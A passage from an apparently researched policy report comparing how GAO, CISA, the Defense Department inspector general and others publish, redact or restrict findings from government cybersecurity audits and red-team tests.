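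GAO's *Information Security* (2018), on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), explains how GAO turned a restricted report into a public one. The auditors deleted the names of systems and networks, removed the links between faults and particular systems, and left out certain details about the faults and the controls. They also dropped an appendix containing the technical findings and the recommendations for fixing them. The table compares the two audits.

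| | FDA, 2016 | CDC, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems examined | 7 of more than 80 | 24 of about 750 |
| Technical weaknesses | 87 | 94 |
| Technical recommendations, details restricted | 166 | 184 |
| Recommendations on the security program | 15 | 11 |
| Published progress on the technical recommendations | None on GAO's status page | 102 of 184 carried out by August 2018 |

The table counts the weaknesses and recommendations auditors reported for the chosen systems, and these counts do not show which agency was safer. The CDC audit found only seven more technical weaknesses across more than three times as many systems, but 14 of its 24 systems were supporting infrastructure, and the two groups of systems may differ in many other ways.

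GAO issued its restricted report on the CDC in June 2018 and the public one in December. In between, it checked which repairs the CDC had made by examining documents, testing controls or interviewing the responsible officials. By the time the public report came out, the CDC had carried out more than half of the technical recommendations, and readers could see how many remained. For the FDA, GAO's status page marks all 15 public recommendations as implemented but leaves out the 166 technical ones. The FDA said in a public statement that it expected to complete the remaining technical work within the next year. Judging by the CDC report, GAO could publish the number of completed repairs for every such audit while still protecting the details.

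A restricted report can contain much more alarming material than these totals suggest. On June 20, 2018, a House subcommittee met to discuss the CDC audit and voted 12 to 0 to continue in private, ending the public part after five minutes. But the hearing record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Examination of the GAO Audit Series of HHS Cybersecurity* (2019), includes a written statement in which the committee's chairman, Greg Walden, described "Finding 38", a vulnerability that had existed for nearly seven years and might have let an attacker on the Internet reach any networked device at the CDC. He added that the CDC's detection was so poor that the agency might not have noticed an intrusion.

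Walden also wrote that nearly a quarter of the CDC recommendations appeared to duplicate vulnerabilities from the FDA audit. Both agencies belong to the Department of Health and Human Services, so the overlap suggests that lessons were not passed on within the department. Only someone with both restricted reports could have made the comparison, because the public versions give totals by category and the categories differ. GAO could have published the overlap as a single number, though such numbers need clear definitions. Walden wrote that the FDA audit found 165 vulnerabilities, while GAO had counted 87 weaknesses and 166 recommendations.

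### Who has the last word

GAO gave CDC officials a draft of the public report and asked them to comment on its sensitivity and confirm that publication would not endanger the agency's systems. The Pentagon cleared the 2018 weapons report for release after a security review.

The Federation of American Scientists (2015), a research group that has long followed government secrecy, explained that GAO may not release information that an executive agency has classified or controlled. GAO itself labeled the first CDC report "limited official use only," but it says on its website that the agencies it audits decide whether a product contains classified or controlled information.

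GAO does decide its own conclusions, as the FDA audit shows. The Department of Health and Human Services objected that the auditors had not used a standard method of assessing risk and had not found an elevated risk that trade secrets would leak. GAO printed the objections and replied that a full risk assessment was the FDA's job, and that the FDA had not determined the likelihood and impact of threats for the systems under review. It also rejected the second objection, because the weaknesses exposed sensitive data to unnecessary risk. The department argued that one research network held no trade secrets, and GAO responded that the FDA had not adequately isolated that network from systems with sensitive data.

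The FDA also objected that "limited findings should not be broadly applied" to all its technology. GAO had made much the same point about its sample of seven systems, but added that several of the weaknesses were in supporting systems connected to many others. Outside readers cannot settle the disagreement because the technical evidence is in the restricted report.

The review gives audited officials some influence over how bad they look. They know best which details are dangerous, but they also have the most to lose from embarrassing ones. Nothing in the public FDA or CDC reports suggests that officials abused the review, but readers couldn't tell if they had, as with the test office's articles. Readers also can't count on getting a public version. A GAO report on the F-35, for example, was withheld in 2026.

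### The list of restricted products

Until October 2015, GAO did not index its restricted reports, so even members of Congress could be unaware that one existed. Complaints from some members and their staff led GAO to publish a list of titles. A congressional staffer told the Federation of American Scientists that not everyone in Congress wanted the list published and that resolving the issue took about a year.

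The February 2023 copy of GAO's *Restricted Reports* covers products issued since September 30, 2014. Each entry normally gives a title, a date and a report number that ends in C for classified or SU for controlled unclassified information. GAO omits titles that are themselves classified, as well as reports that focus on a single intelligence agency. Many listed products also have a public version. Congressional offices can request the restricted versions from GAO.

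GAO often puts its conclusion in a report's title, so the title alone can be informative. A 2019 title states that the Federal Communications Commission had improved its electronic comment system but needed to fix further weaknesses in its controls. A 2021 title states that the Pentagon needed to better manage cyber risks to its utility control systems. Neither title would help an attacker much, but a journalist or legislator can learn from them which agency to ask.

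The list also shows delays. In 2013 the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked GAO to audit four health agencies, including the FDA, the CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). At the 2018 hearing Walden announced that the NIH was next. The list includes a restricted report on NIH cybersecurity dated June 30, 2021, three years after the hearing and eight years after the request. The report's title mentions deficiencies but, like the rest of the list, does not show how many there were or whether anyone has fixed them.

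### GAO's work in 2025 and 2026

GAO published no obvious successor to the 2018 weapons report in 2025 or 2026, though it may have done similar work in restricted form. Its recent public reports on weapons are mainly about other problems. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, emphasizes delays and costs, and *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) covers the reorganization of the Pentagon test office.

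A GAO report on how the Pentagon tests its weapons, which reached the press in December 2025, is more useful for comparison. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a news article, GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. GAO named the T-7A Red Hawk, a new training aircraft, as a program whose officials had struggled to get data in time and to transfer large files under cybersecurity rules. GAO is evidently willing to name a weapon when discussing a management problem. It kept the weapons in the 2018 report anonymous because their vulnerabilities were classified.

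GAO also still makes restricted recommendations to civilian agencies. In a fiscal 2026 letter to the State Department's chief information officer, GAO counted 95 open recommendations, some of them sensitive. The letter names the department and the official responsible for the work, while the 2018 weapons report could not identify any program.

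## Accounts of one break-in with the victim unnamed: CISA advisories

In its red-team advisories, CISA describes a break-in step by step, sometimes down to the commands the testers typed, but does not name the victim. It published three of these advisories between February 2023 and November 2024, and a fourth, about two organizations, in August 2026. When GAO audits a civilian agency, by contrast, it names the agency and withholds the technical faults.

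### One attack from start to finish

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a test of about three months at a critical infrastructure organization that had requested it. The testers started without inside knowledge and sent tailored phishing emails to 13 employees. One employee ran two malicious files, but a security product the testers hadn't known about blocked them and raised an alert, which nobody read.

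The team then searched the organization's Internet-facing machines and found a web shell on one server, a small program that lets whoever finds it run commands on the machine. It was probably left over from the organization's disclosure program, in which outsiders look for flaws and report them. The server ran outdated software with a known flaw. The security staff had warned management about the software, but management had accepted the risk. After an outsider in the disclosure program broke in through the flaw, management supported a protective filter, but the staff set it only to watch traffic, not block it.

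The team could read a shared drive from the web server, with the files of hundreds of users. It found 61 private keys, which work like passwords for logging in to servers. Two of the accounts they belonged to had full control of hundreds of machines. About two weeks after getting in, the team took over a domain controller, the server that checks logins for a Windows network. It could then move to nearly any Windows computer in the organization.

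CISA had meanwhile reported the web shell and the flaw to the organization, because a real attacker could easily have used them. The defenders took the site off the Internet, declared an incident a week later, and over several weeks reduced the team's access to four machines. The testers and their contacts in the organization then agreed that the defenders would stop blocking the team and only report what they saw. The team eventually reached some of the organization's sensitive systems, including a screen for monitoring status and alarms, but found no way into the network that held the industrial equipment.

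Several of the faults, such as an old server or an unprotected key file, might look tolerable in an audit that lists them separately. The account is useful to other defenders because it shows how the faults combined. But it doesn't establish how far a real intruder would have got, because the outcome also depended on the rules of the test. The defenders began their hunt only after CISA's notice, and the team kept going partly because the defenders stood down.

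### What CISA gives and what it withholds

The table compares the four advisories. The 2026 column draws on three sources: Bennet's *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (2026); *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), from IntelFusions, a small news site; and *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), WaterISAC's summary for water companies.

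| | February 2023 (AA23-059A) | July 2024 (AA24-193A) | November 2024 (AA24-326A) | August 2026 (AA26-237A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | Large critical infrastructure organization, sector not given | Large civilian federal organization | Critical infrastructure organization, sector not given | A government services body and a water utility |
| Test | Three months in 2022 | About eight months in 2023 | About three months, year not given | Two tests at the same time |
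| Way in | Phishing | Unpatched web server; phishing | Web shell left on a server | Government body: default passwords, then phishing |
| Furthest reach | Workstations connected to sensitive systems | Entire Windows network, then another agency | Some sensitive systems | Entire Windows network and sensitive systems at both |
| What defenders did | Reacted to 3 of 13 provoked events | Investigated parts of the attack, missed its extent | Removed much of the team's access on Linux, noticed little on Windows | Water utility isolated machines within minutes; government body did nothing |
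| Main lessons | Learn what normal activity looks like and monitor for departures from it | Use several layers of defense, keep better logs, reduce bureaucracy | Rely less on software on individual machines, train staff, take known risks seriously | Filter alerts, remove internal barriers, secure cloud services |

In the 2023 and 2024 advisories, CISA tagged most of the testers' steps with codes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. T1566, for example, stands for phishing, and T1558.001 for forging the master ticket that a Windows network accepts as proof of identity. Defenders can look up a code and check whether their own tools would detect the method. Attackers gain less because the catalog is already public, but they do learn which methods worked together.

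CISA left out the organizations' names and locations and most exact dates. It replaced the names of offices and accounts with labels such as "Site 5" and "ACCOUNT 1". It named some products but not others. It gave the public number of the flaw that let its team into the federal organization in 2023 and named the Oracle software that contained it. It also named Windows Server 2012 R2, whose default settings helped the testers in two of the cases. But in the November 2024 advisory, it did not name the security products that failed to stop the team. In the first advisory, CISA (2023) also left out the name of the device-management software its testers used to take control of employees' workstations.

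CISA probably named the weaknesses because they were already public, and left out the security product because naming it would show attackers what the organization uses and embarrass the product's maker. The omission leaves other customers unaware that the product missed the attack, which they would want to know. CISA urges software makers in general to eliminate default passwords and build in better security, but a general appeal puts little pressure on any one of them.

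Some of the details narrow down who the victim was. The organization in the 2023 advisory had more than three million Internet addresses within the scope of the test, and few organizations control that many. The federal organization tested in 2023 had a parent body, used Solaris (a now uncommon operating system) and had network connections to at least one other agency. None of these facts names the victim, but someone who combined them with public contracts and job advertisements might make a good guess, and AI tools may make such a search easier. The sector labels in the 2026 advisory are safer because a description such as "water utility" fits many thousands of organizations. A sector label would hide very little in an industry with a handful of firms.

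The summaries at the front of the advisories can also be more alarming than the details that follow. In the 2023 summary, CISA wrote that the organization did not detect any of the team's activity, even when the testers tried to provoke a response. But a table later in the advisory shows that the organization reacted to three of 13 such attempts. Someone isolated a computer that was collecting data about the network, antivirus software removed a malicious file, and four employees reported a fake ransomware attack.

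The July 2024 summary has a similar problem. It describes the team as undetected throughout the first phase, which lasted roughly five months, but according to the body of the advisory, system administrators spent weeks investigating strange behavior the team had caused, and security products quarantined several of its tools. The administrators never told the security operations center, the office responsible for spotting intrusions, and that office didn't always review its alerts. The detailed account is more useful to a manager than the summary because it points to a failure of communication rather than a lack of equipment.

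### From test to advisory

After a private operator asks for a red-team test, CISA agrees on the general terms with trusted agents, the few people at the organization who know about the test. In the tests described in the 2023 and November 2024 advisories, the trusted agents chose the sensitive systems that the team should try to reach. They also determined whether things the defenders had found belonged to the testers. CISA told them about the most dangerous flaws promptly instead of waiting for the final report.

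Federal agencies have less choice, because section 3553 of title 44 of the U.S. Code lets CISA look for threats and vulnerabilities in their systems with or without advance notice or permission. CISA used this power for the 2023 test, which was part of a program called SILENTSHIELD. In that program, the team imitates a foreign government's hackers for months, then works with the defenders to improve their methods. Some people at the organization knew about the "no-notice" test while it was under way. CISA reported the unpatched server to trusted agents there too, and informed the security operations center after five months.

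Bennet reports that CISA delivered a findings report after each of the two tests in the 2026 advisory and worked with both organizations on the public text. CISA (2024) announced that the July 2024 advisory was released "in coordination with the assessed organization", and the other two advisories contain the same phrase. The federal organization therefore had a part in the publication, even though CISA did not need its permission to run the test.

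CISA doesn't explain what coordination involves, and the advisories don't show whether an organization can veto publication, who settles a disagreement, or which passages either side removed. One copy of the November 2024 advisory still carries a draft label, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, and a note that the text will be released as TLP:CLEAR. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, a scheme for marking how widely recipients may share a document, the draft label restricts a document to the recipient's own organization and the final one removes all limits. The draft therefore seems to have circulated in restricted form, presumably so that the tested organization could check it.

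The published texts can be blunt. CISA wrote that leaders at the organization in the November 2024 advisory had misjudged a risk their own staff had identified, and it blamed bureaucracy for part of the federal organization's failure. Anonymity probably makes this candor possible, since a named organization would have good reason to object to such passages. Each of the three advisories also has a section on the organization's strengths, which may reflect the organization's influence on the text but is also informative. In the 2023 case, the team couldn't crack any of 610 service account passwords and couldn't enter one sensitive system because it required a second proof of identity.

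The delay before publication is only partly documented. The 2023 advisory appeared two to eleven months after its test ended, depending on when in 2022 the test took place. The gap for the SILENTSHIELD advisory was roughly six to ten months. The November 2024 advisory doesn't give the year of its test, and Bennet gives no dates for the 2026 tests. For comparison, the Pentagon test office's public article on the F/A-18's infrared pod came out sixteen months after the cyber test.

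CISA doesn't explain the delay either, but the delay leaves time for repairs. By the time of the SILENTSHIELD advisory, the federal organization had removed more than 30 percent of its service accounts (accounts that programs use to log in) and rebuilt whole groups of servers. It was still considering how to improve its identity management system and planning to add monitoring around its most critical servers. Publishing its name at that point could have directed attackers to weaknesses it hadn't yet fixed.

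The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 gives private operators some further protection. A company can voluntarily submit security information to the Department of Homeland Security and ask the department to protect it. If the information qualifies, the department may not release it under the Freedom of Information Act, and other parties generally may not use it directly against the company in a civil suit. The act permits disclosure to Congress and GAO, so a committee could in principle obtain details that the public cannot.

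CISA may have relied on this act for its red-team tests, but that is an inference. In the introductions to the advisories, it cites the statutes that allow it to conduct the tests, but no rule about what it may publish. The act clearly suits network plans that a company hands over, but it is less clear whether the act covers what CISA's own team discovered inside the network. A federal organization would normally have to rely on the CUI rules and the ordinary exemptions, and would face the difficulties that *Milner* created.

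### What a single case can show

A detailed account of one break-in is good evidence of why defenders missed an attack, and it includes facts that a count of vulnerabilities would leave out. At the federal organization, a bug in one of the testers' tools sent 8 gigabytes of traffic out of the network in one afternoon without raising an alarm. The team also found a password file that a former employee had left on an open drive, and two of the accounts it used had passwords more than eight years old. Some defenders discussed their investigation through accounts on the network that the team controlled.

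The 2026 advisory adds a comparison of two organizations that the team attacked at the same time with nearly identical methods. According to IntelFusions, staff at the water utility caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the government body, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones, and the testers read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed the intrusion.

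News reports differed on what this meant. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, wrote that the water utility quickly shut down the attempt, while Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, emphasized that both organizations lost control of their networks. Bennet's account shows how both can be true. After the utility's defenders isolated the first intrusion, the team switched to an "assumed breach", a test that starts with the attacker already inside. The defenders caught some of that activity too, but not enough to stop the team. The utility was much better at detection, but a determined attacker with a foothold could still have taken over its network. Two organizations are also too few to support Starks's headline claim about whole sectors.

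The same limit applies to the advisories generally. CISA doesn't explain how it chooses which tests to publish, and it may prefer instructive failures. Some faults recur. In both the 2023 and the November 2024 advisory, computers had a risky setting that stores the login tickets of everyone who connects to them (52 computers in one case and 42 in the other). In the November advisory, CISA also made a rare general statement that its red teams usually gain access to the directory controlling a Windows network and seldom meet defenders who can secure and monitor it well. Like GAO in its 2018 weapons report, CISA did not say how many tests the statement was based on.

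CISA's yearly statistics on risk and vulnerability assessments give a better idea of how common a failure is. These assessments are shorter than the red-team operations, and CISA pools their results. In the 121 assessments it analyzed for fiscal year 2022, valid accounts were the most common successful way in, at about 54 percent. A valid account might be a former employee's login that nobody had removed, or an administrator's account with its default password. This is good evidence that organizations should clean up old accounts before they buy more advanced defenses. But the organizations were not a random sample, and many had volunteered, so the percentage may not hold for critical infrastructure as a whole. It also doesn't show why nobody removed the accounts, which a detailed case can help explain.

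Neither product publicly identifies who is responsible for a failure. After CISA warned the federal organization about its unpatched server, the organization took more than two weeks to install a patch that was already available. In the same passage, CISA wrote that an unknown third party had exploited the flaw, without making clear whether this happened at the tested organization or elsewhere. A legislator would reasonably want to know whether real intruders had exploited the flaw there and why the repair took so long, but, as with GAO's weapons report, she cannot tell whom to ask. Similarly, the private organizations' customers, shareholders and regulators can read that an organization's leaders accepted a risk they shouldn't have, but they cannot tell whether it is the company that supplies their electricity or water.

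### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 the Trump administration ended contracts that supplied some of CISA's testers. Christopher Chenoweth, who worked under one of those contracts, wrote that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body, had eliminated his entire red team and its support staff. He said the cut affected more than 100 people and that a second red team lost its contract soon afterward, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts*. CISA denied that it had "laid off" its red team. It said that it had ended contracts to remove duplication, that its own employees kept their jobs, and that its red teams were working "without interruption".

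Both accounts can be true, because contractors can lose their work while government employees keep theirs. CISA said the work continued but did not state how many testers it had before and after, so readers can't tell from its statement how much of the work continued.

The agency as a whole kept shrinking, and had lost almost 1,000 employees by October 2025, Harris (2025) reported in *CISA Hit By More Layoffs Amid Government Shutdown*. In 2026 it also ended six free assessment programs for infrastructure operators, on subjects such as ransomware readiness and incident management. Security executives criticized the decision in Global Security Mag's *CISA cuts critical infrastructure security services, concerns grow over the shrinking agency*. One of them, Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, estimated that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce in 18 months, though it had also begun making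 offers for 329 critical positions. He conceded that no public data showed how many operators had used the six programs. The executives did not list red-team tests among the services that ended.

The effect on publication is also uncertain. The next advisory about a red-team test came 21 months after the one from November 2024. The longest earlier gap was more than 16 months, but with so few advisories the difference could easily be chance. Between those two advisories, in July 2025, CISA (2025) and the Coast Guard described a threat hunt, a search for real intruders, at an unnamed infrastructure organization that had invited them. They found several weaknesses but no intruder, and CISA again coordinated the text with the organization. The August 2026 advisory shows that CISA could still publish detailed accounts after the cuts. It is weaker evidence about the agency's capacity to test, because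 the two tests may have taken place before some of the cuts.

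## Redacted and later released reports

A redacted report is the original document with passages removed, unlike a CISA advisory, which is written afresh for the public. Readers can see where text was removed and sometimes who removed it. The fullest example on red teams comes from the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), an internal watchdog that has twice checked what military organizations did after a red team tested them.

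### What became of the findings

DoD OIG's *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams' Effectiveness* (2012) was originally classified Secret, and DoD OIG later released a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act. The auditors chose seven missions that red teams from the National Security Agency (NSA), Army, Navy and Air Force carried out in 2010 and 2011. Unlike GAO's weapons auditors, they went to the sites with technical specialists and tested whether the flaws the red teams had found were still there.

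Fifteen of 59 vulnerabilities remained uncorrected. All five organizations whose repairs could be tested had left at least one vulnerability open. Repairs on the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise could not be checked because the ship was at sea and the testers needed to be aboard. The missions were not a statistical sample, so the share of vulnerabilities left open across the military may have been higher or lower.

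Some organizations said they hadn't fixed problems because they had no money for the repair, couldn't find a solution, or had wrongly assumed that somebody had already dealt with them. At Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, staff kept wearing their badges in plain view outside the base's facilities even after extra training. Other organizations had never heard of the findings, and the red teams were partly to blame. After testing the headquarters of the Kansas National Guard, the Air Force team briefed the chief information officer but wrote no report, so the official in charge of communications there didn't know that diagrams of a Secret network, with its addresses, were in a shared folder on an unclassified one. At Kirtland, the Air Force team presented 28 findings in a briefing but included only 14 in its written report because its commander considered the rest insignificant. One omitted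 finding was that information from the Secret network was stored on the unclassified network.

Military rules required copies of red-team reports to go to several central offices, including the Pentagon test office. This did not happen in any of the six cases the auditors examined. The Army team had agreed not to release its report outside the tested organization, the Air Force team had made a similar promise orally, and the Navy team regarded its reports as an internal matter. NSA argued that the rules left distribution to the tested organization. The Air Force commander replied that his teams were trainers and should not be viewed as "inspectors", and that they sometimes agreed not to attribute results to make an exercise realistic.

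CISA offers a similar arrangement to organizations that volunteer, leaving their names out of its advisories. But CISA still sees every result, while in this case the central offices could not check whether the same flaw recurred across bases. The tested organizations and their testers had restricted who could read the results long before anyone considered public release.

### What the redactors removed

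Most redactions in the 2012 report are labeled with the exemption and the office that claimed it. The table lists the main redactions.

| Exemption | Claimed by | Example of a cut | What a reader can still see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: classified information | Mainly the Secretary of Defense's office and the Joint Staff | Examples of the findings missing from the Kirtland report | That 14 were missing, and one of them |
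| 3: protected by another statute | NSA | NSA's entry in the list of missions | A footnote naming NSA among the tested organizations |
| 6: personal privacy | DoD OIG | Name of the official who classified the report | The official's position, in part |
| 7(E): law enforcement techniques | DoD OIG | Part of a letter from Army Cyber Command | The auditors' paraphrase of the letter |

The redactors justified withholding the classified passages by citing three sections of Obama's executive order on classification, which cover military operations, intelligence methods and vulnerabilities. Because they cited all three together, readers can learn little from the citations about why a particular sentence is missing.

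The last row of the table shows how a reader can check a redaction against the rest of the document. Army Cyber Command commented on a proposal for a standard report format, and DoD OIG redacted the comment in the letter at the back of the report. But it left unredacted the auditors' earlier summary of the comment, which says the command feared that a standard format would limit its use of human intelligence (information from people) during red-team missions. Either the redaction was unnecessary or the redactors overlooked the summary. The choice of exemption is also doubtful, because Exemption 7 fits military network tests poorly.

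Readers can fill another gap by subtraction. Kansas and two Army organizations account for 28 of the 59 vulnerabilities in the published figures, so the other 31 must belong to NSA and Kirtland. That number is almost useless to an adversary, but the same method could expose something important in a document with more sensitive totals.

The redactors removed most of the chapter on how the military certifies its red teams. They left its headings, including one about a certification vote on the Air Force team that lacked a quorum. The summary at the front still includes the main finding, that the process did not test whether team members were good at their work. This matters for every published result described so far, because a clean result from an unskilled team is weak evidence of security.

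### The follow-up audit

DoD OIG published its *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* in March 2020, four days after the date on the report. The auditors checked whether the red teams and the organizations they tested had corrected the problems found in 2012. They concluded that organizations still did not consistently fix vulnerabilities or include the rest in formal repair plans.

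The full report is classified, according to DoD OIG's listing on the government's website for inspector general reports. In June 2026 the listing still showed four open recommendations. In one, DoD OIG told Southern Command, which directs American forces in Latin America and the Caribbean, to rank its unfixed red-team findings by risk and fix the most dangerous immediately. The Pentagon test office seldom links a command to a bad result in its annual report, but this listing does so publicly. A legislator could ask Southern Command why the recommendation was still open after six years, although the listing doesn't show how many flaws remain or how serious they are.

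The DoD OIG had also planned to audit how the department fixes flaws found in tests of new weapons and other acquisition programs. It ended the project in January 2020 in a memorandum filed as *Audit of Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020). The audit might have shown whether the flaws that testers keep finding in the F-35 are old ones.

### The dispute over Kennedy airport

The labels in the military audit show who wanted a redaction, but not whether anyone objected. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) objected in print in *Audit of Security Controls for DHS Information Systems at John F. Kennedy* (2015), a report on computer security at the New York airport. The audit was an inspection, not a red-team attack. The auditors walked through computer rooms, interviewed staff and watched scans of the servers.

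The office of John Roth, inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, sent the department a draft report on July 22, 2014, and asked for comments within 30 days. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) marked several passages as Sensitive Security Information, a legal category for information that could harm transportation security if released. An inspector general may not print such passages in a public report. Roth wrote to TSA's administrator in November and December to contest the markings but received no reply. The office that had made the markings upheld them on January 13, 2015. Government Executive (2015) noted that the administrator had left his post by the time the report appeared.

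Roth published the report with the redactions and placed his two letters at the front. He argued that earlier public reports on the Dallas and Atlanta airports contained the same kind of table and nearly the same wording. In the Kennedy report, TSA had marked tables of server flaws in the chapters on its own systems and the customs agency's, but not an equivalent table about the immigration agency. He added that the flaws were generic and that a photograph of an exposed equipment cabinet did not reveal the cabinet's location. In the DHS OIG press release *IG Protests TSA's Edits of Audit Report* (2015), he called the markings an abuse and said he feared that officials wanted to conceal negative information.

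The department replied that the law required it to protect sensitive data and that it had weighed the public's right to know, according to Nextgov's *TSA and Inspectors Tussle Over Redactions in JFK Tech Audit* (2015). It also said that it had resolved existing vulnerabilities and secured the equipment against unauthorized access. Officials didn't explain publicly why each passage was dangerous. They could have argued that a new table about Kennedy could be harmful even though one about Dallas had been published, because the new table describes other servers and more recent flaws. They could also have argued that the earlier decision to publish may have been a mistake.

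Roth seems to have had the stronger argument about the server tables. The auditors had watched the scan of TSA's servers in February 2014, eleven months before publication, and the redacted cells held only the number of critical, high and medium flaws on two servers. If the department had fixed those flaws, as it said, the numbers could hardly help an attacker. TSA also needed to explain why it treated the three agencies' tables differently. The cabinet redaction is harder to judge because someone could look for the cabinet in the terminal, although locking it would have addressed that risk.

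The unredacted parts include embarrassing findings. Of the 21 TSA computer rooms inspected, 14 had no fire extinguisher, and five of those had no fire suppression system either. Staff had propped open the door to the room where they examine X-ray images of suspicious luggage so that an air conditioner could vent. The department let the auditors print photographs of that door, which is some evidence that it did not redact findings just because they looked bad.

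Roth sent the complete report to the congressional committees that oversee the department, but other readers had to wait. Musgrave asked for the correspondence about the markings in *DHS OIG*, a request posted on the public records site MuckRock. In April 2024, the site still listed the request, which had gone to appeal, as awaiting a response.

The dispute recurred in December 2016, when the inspector general's office had to remove six pieces of information from a summary of its airport audits even though it had already published them, MeriTalk reported. One concerned warning lights on backup batteries in server rooms at Dallas/Fort Worth, according to HSToday. The redactions protected nothing, because anyone could find the missing words in the older report. Roth later cited both episodes in testimony to Congress as examples of TSA's aggressive approach to redaction.

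### Eligible Receiver 97

The Joint Chiefs of Staff held a secret exercise, Eligible Receiver 97, in June 1997. An NSA red team played hackers working for a hostile state and used tools that anyone could find on the Internet to break into real military networks, including some at Pacific Command. The team only simulated its attacks on civilian power grids and emergency telephone systems.

The public first heard of the exercise through the press. In April 1998 the *Washington Times* reported in a headline that the game had shut down the American power grid, which did not clearly separate the real intrusions from the simulated ones. The Pentagon confirmed that the exercise had taken place and had exposed serious weaknesses, and that June NSA's director, Kenneth Minihan, discussed it before a Senate committee. Outsiders could not check the claims from any of these accounts. George Smith, who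 edited a newsletter on computer security, complained at the time that officials were asking the public to take an alarming story on trust.

Twenty years later, the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, published declassified documents on the exercise. They confirm that the intrusions into military networks were real. They also show that the exercise included mock terrorist attacks and hostage-takings, so it tested the government's response to a wider crisis as well as its computer defenses.

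Officials who could read the results of Eligible Receiver acted on them. In December 1998 the Pentagon set up a joint task force to defend its networks, and the exercise was one of the main reasons. Secrecy did more harm to the wider debate. For two decades people cited the exercise as proof of what hackers could do to the country, without knowing the conditions of the test. A single page in 1998 stating which attacks were real and which existed only on paper would have corrected the public account of the exercise, and probably would not have helped an intruder.

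### The missile defense report of 2006

In early 2006, the Pentagon's inspector general published a report criticizing the security of the communications network that links the radars, launch sites and command centers of the ground-based missile defense system. The Pentagon then removed the report from its website, but the trade paper *Federal Computer Week* had posted a copy, so it remained available. The removal may even have drawn attention to the report. If officials had redacted the dangerous sentences before publication, they could have left the rest online.

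### Redaction compared with a rewritten summary

In the Kennedy report, a reader can see a table with its headings intact and its numbers missing, and can request the numbers under the Freedom of Information Act. The request leads to a formal decision, which the requester can appeal within the agency and then in court. Readers can't see where material was cut from the Pentagon test office's program articles. A summary offers less to contest because the author chose what to include. A requester could ask for the full report behind the summary, and would probably receive a redacted copy.

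Redaction also keeps the original wording, including objections from people who disagree with the auditors. In a letter included in the 2012 report, for example, the Kansas National Guard's chief information officer wrote that the network diagrams were not classified, though he had removed them, and that the red team's visit had been an informal "quick-look" between two units. He also complained that the auditors had led him to believe they were evaluating the red team and not his headquarters. Readers may disagree about whether this excuses the slow repairs, but a two-page summary would probably have left it out.

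A good summary writer can explain technical terms, correct a misleading impression and add news about repairs, as GAO did when it reported how many of its recommendations the CDC had carried out, while a redactor can only delete text. Where redactors deleted a whole chapter, as they did with the one on certifying red teams, readers would have learned more from a few paragraphs written for the public than they do from the surviving headings. The surviving text can also reveal what the redactors meant to hide, which is more dangerous when the missing item is a route into a network than when it is a comment on report formats.

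Both forms leave open who should make the redactions. TSA marked the passages about its own failings for redaction. The inspector general could only object, and TSA itself ruled on the objection. An outside reviewer with the necessary clearance would have been a better judge, provided that the review had a deadline.

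## The restrictions of 2021 and 2026, and whether publication helps attackers

The Pentagon has twice cut back public access to its test office's annual report. In January 2022 it moved details on at least 22 weapons programs into a controlled edition, and a year later it returned to a single public report. In July 2026 it took the whole collection off its public website. Comparing what happened before and after each change shows fairly well what officials wanted to withhold, but it is much weaker evidence on whether attackers had been using the reports, the danger officials cited in 2026.

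### The controlled edition for fiscal 2021

For fiscal 2021, the test office produced an unclassified edition for the public and a fuller one, marked as controlled unclassified information (CUI), for Congress and the Pentagon. Pentagon spokeswoman Jessica Maxwell defended the arrangement in Breaking Defense's *Top oversight Dems to Pentagon*. She said the office had reviewed the department's latest classification guidance and concluded that one edition had to include controlled technical information to give Congress the level of detail it was used to. Congress then asked for a public edition as well. Maxwell added that the office did not approve the guidance or decide which information was controlled.

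According to Maxwell, the second edition let legislators read what they could before, and the office had little choice about the public one. Her explanation is coherent, but it depends on the details having become sensitive. Earlier editions had included the same kinds of detail, and in her reported remarks she does not explain why publishing them had become dangerous.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a member of the Armed Services Committee, called it "simply not credible" that the office could no longer publish unclassified reports after nearly 40 years of doing so (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Urges Department of Defense to Submit Complete Annual Report*, 2022). Four Democrats on the House oversight committee asked the Pentagon to justify the CUI markings for each weapon and to name whoever had made the decision. The Pentagon said it would reply to them directly, so that exchange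 did not make its reasons public.

The R Street Institute (2022) and eleven other groups, which described themselves as ideologically diverse, objected that the director could already put anything an adversary could exploit in a classified annex. They argued that merely inconvenient information didn't belong there and asked the office to go back to one classified and one unclassified version. This is a good argument against hiding poor performance. It is less convincing for technical details that might help an adversary but fall short of the describable damage to national security that classification requires. With only two versions, officials would have to either publish such details or leave them out of the unclassified version, which would also keep them from Pentagon staff without clearances.

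The office returned to a single public report in January 2023. Its director, Nickolas Guertin, still defended the two editions as a way to tell Congress more, but wrote that one public report complied with "both the spirit and letter" of the law, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges*. Congress had amended that law on December 23, 2022, to require an uncontrolled version alongside any controlled one. The timing suggests that pressure from Congress, more than a new judgment about the danger, led to the reversal.

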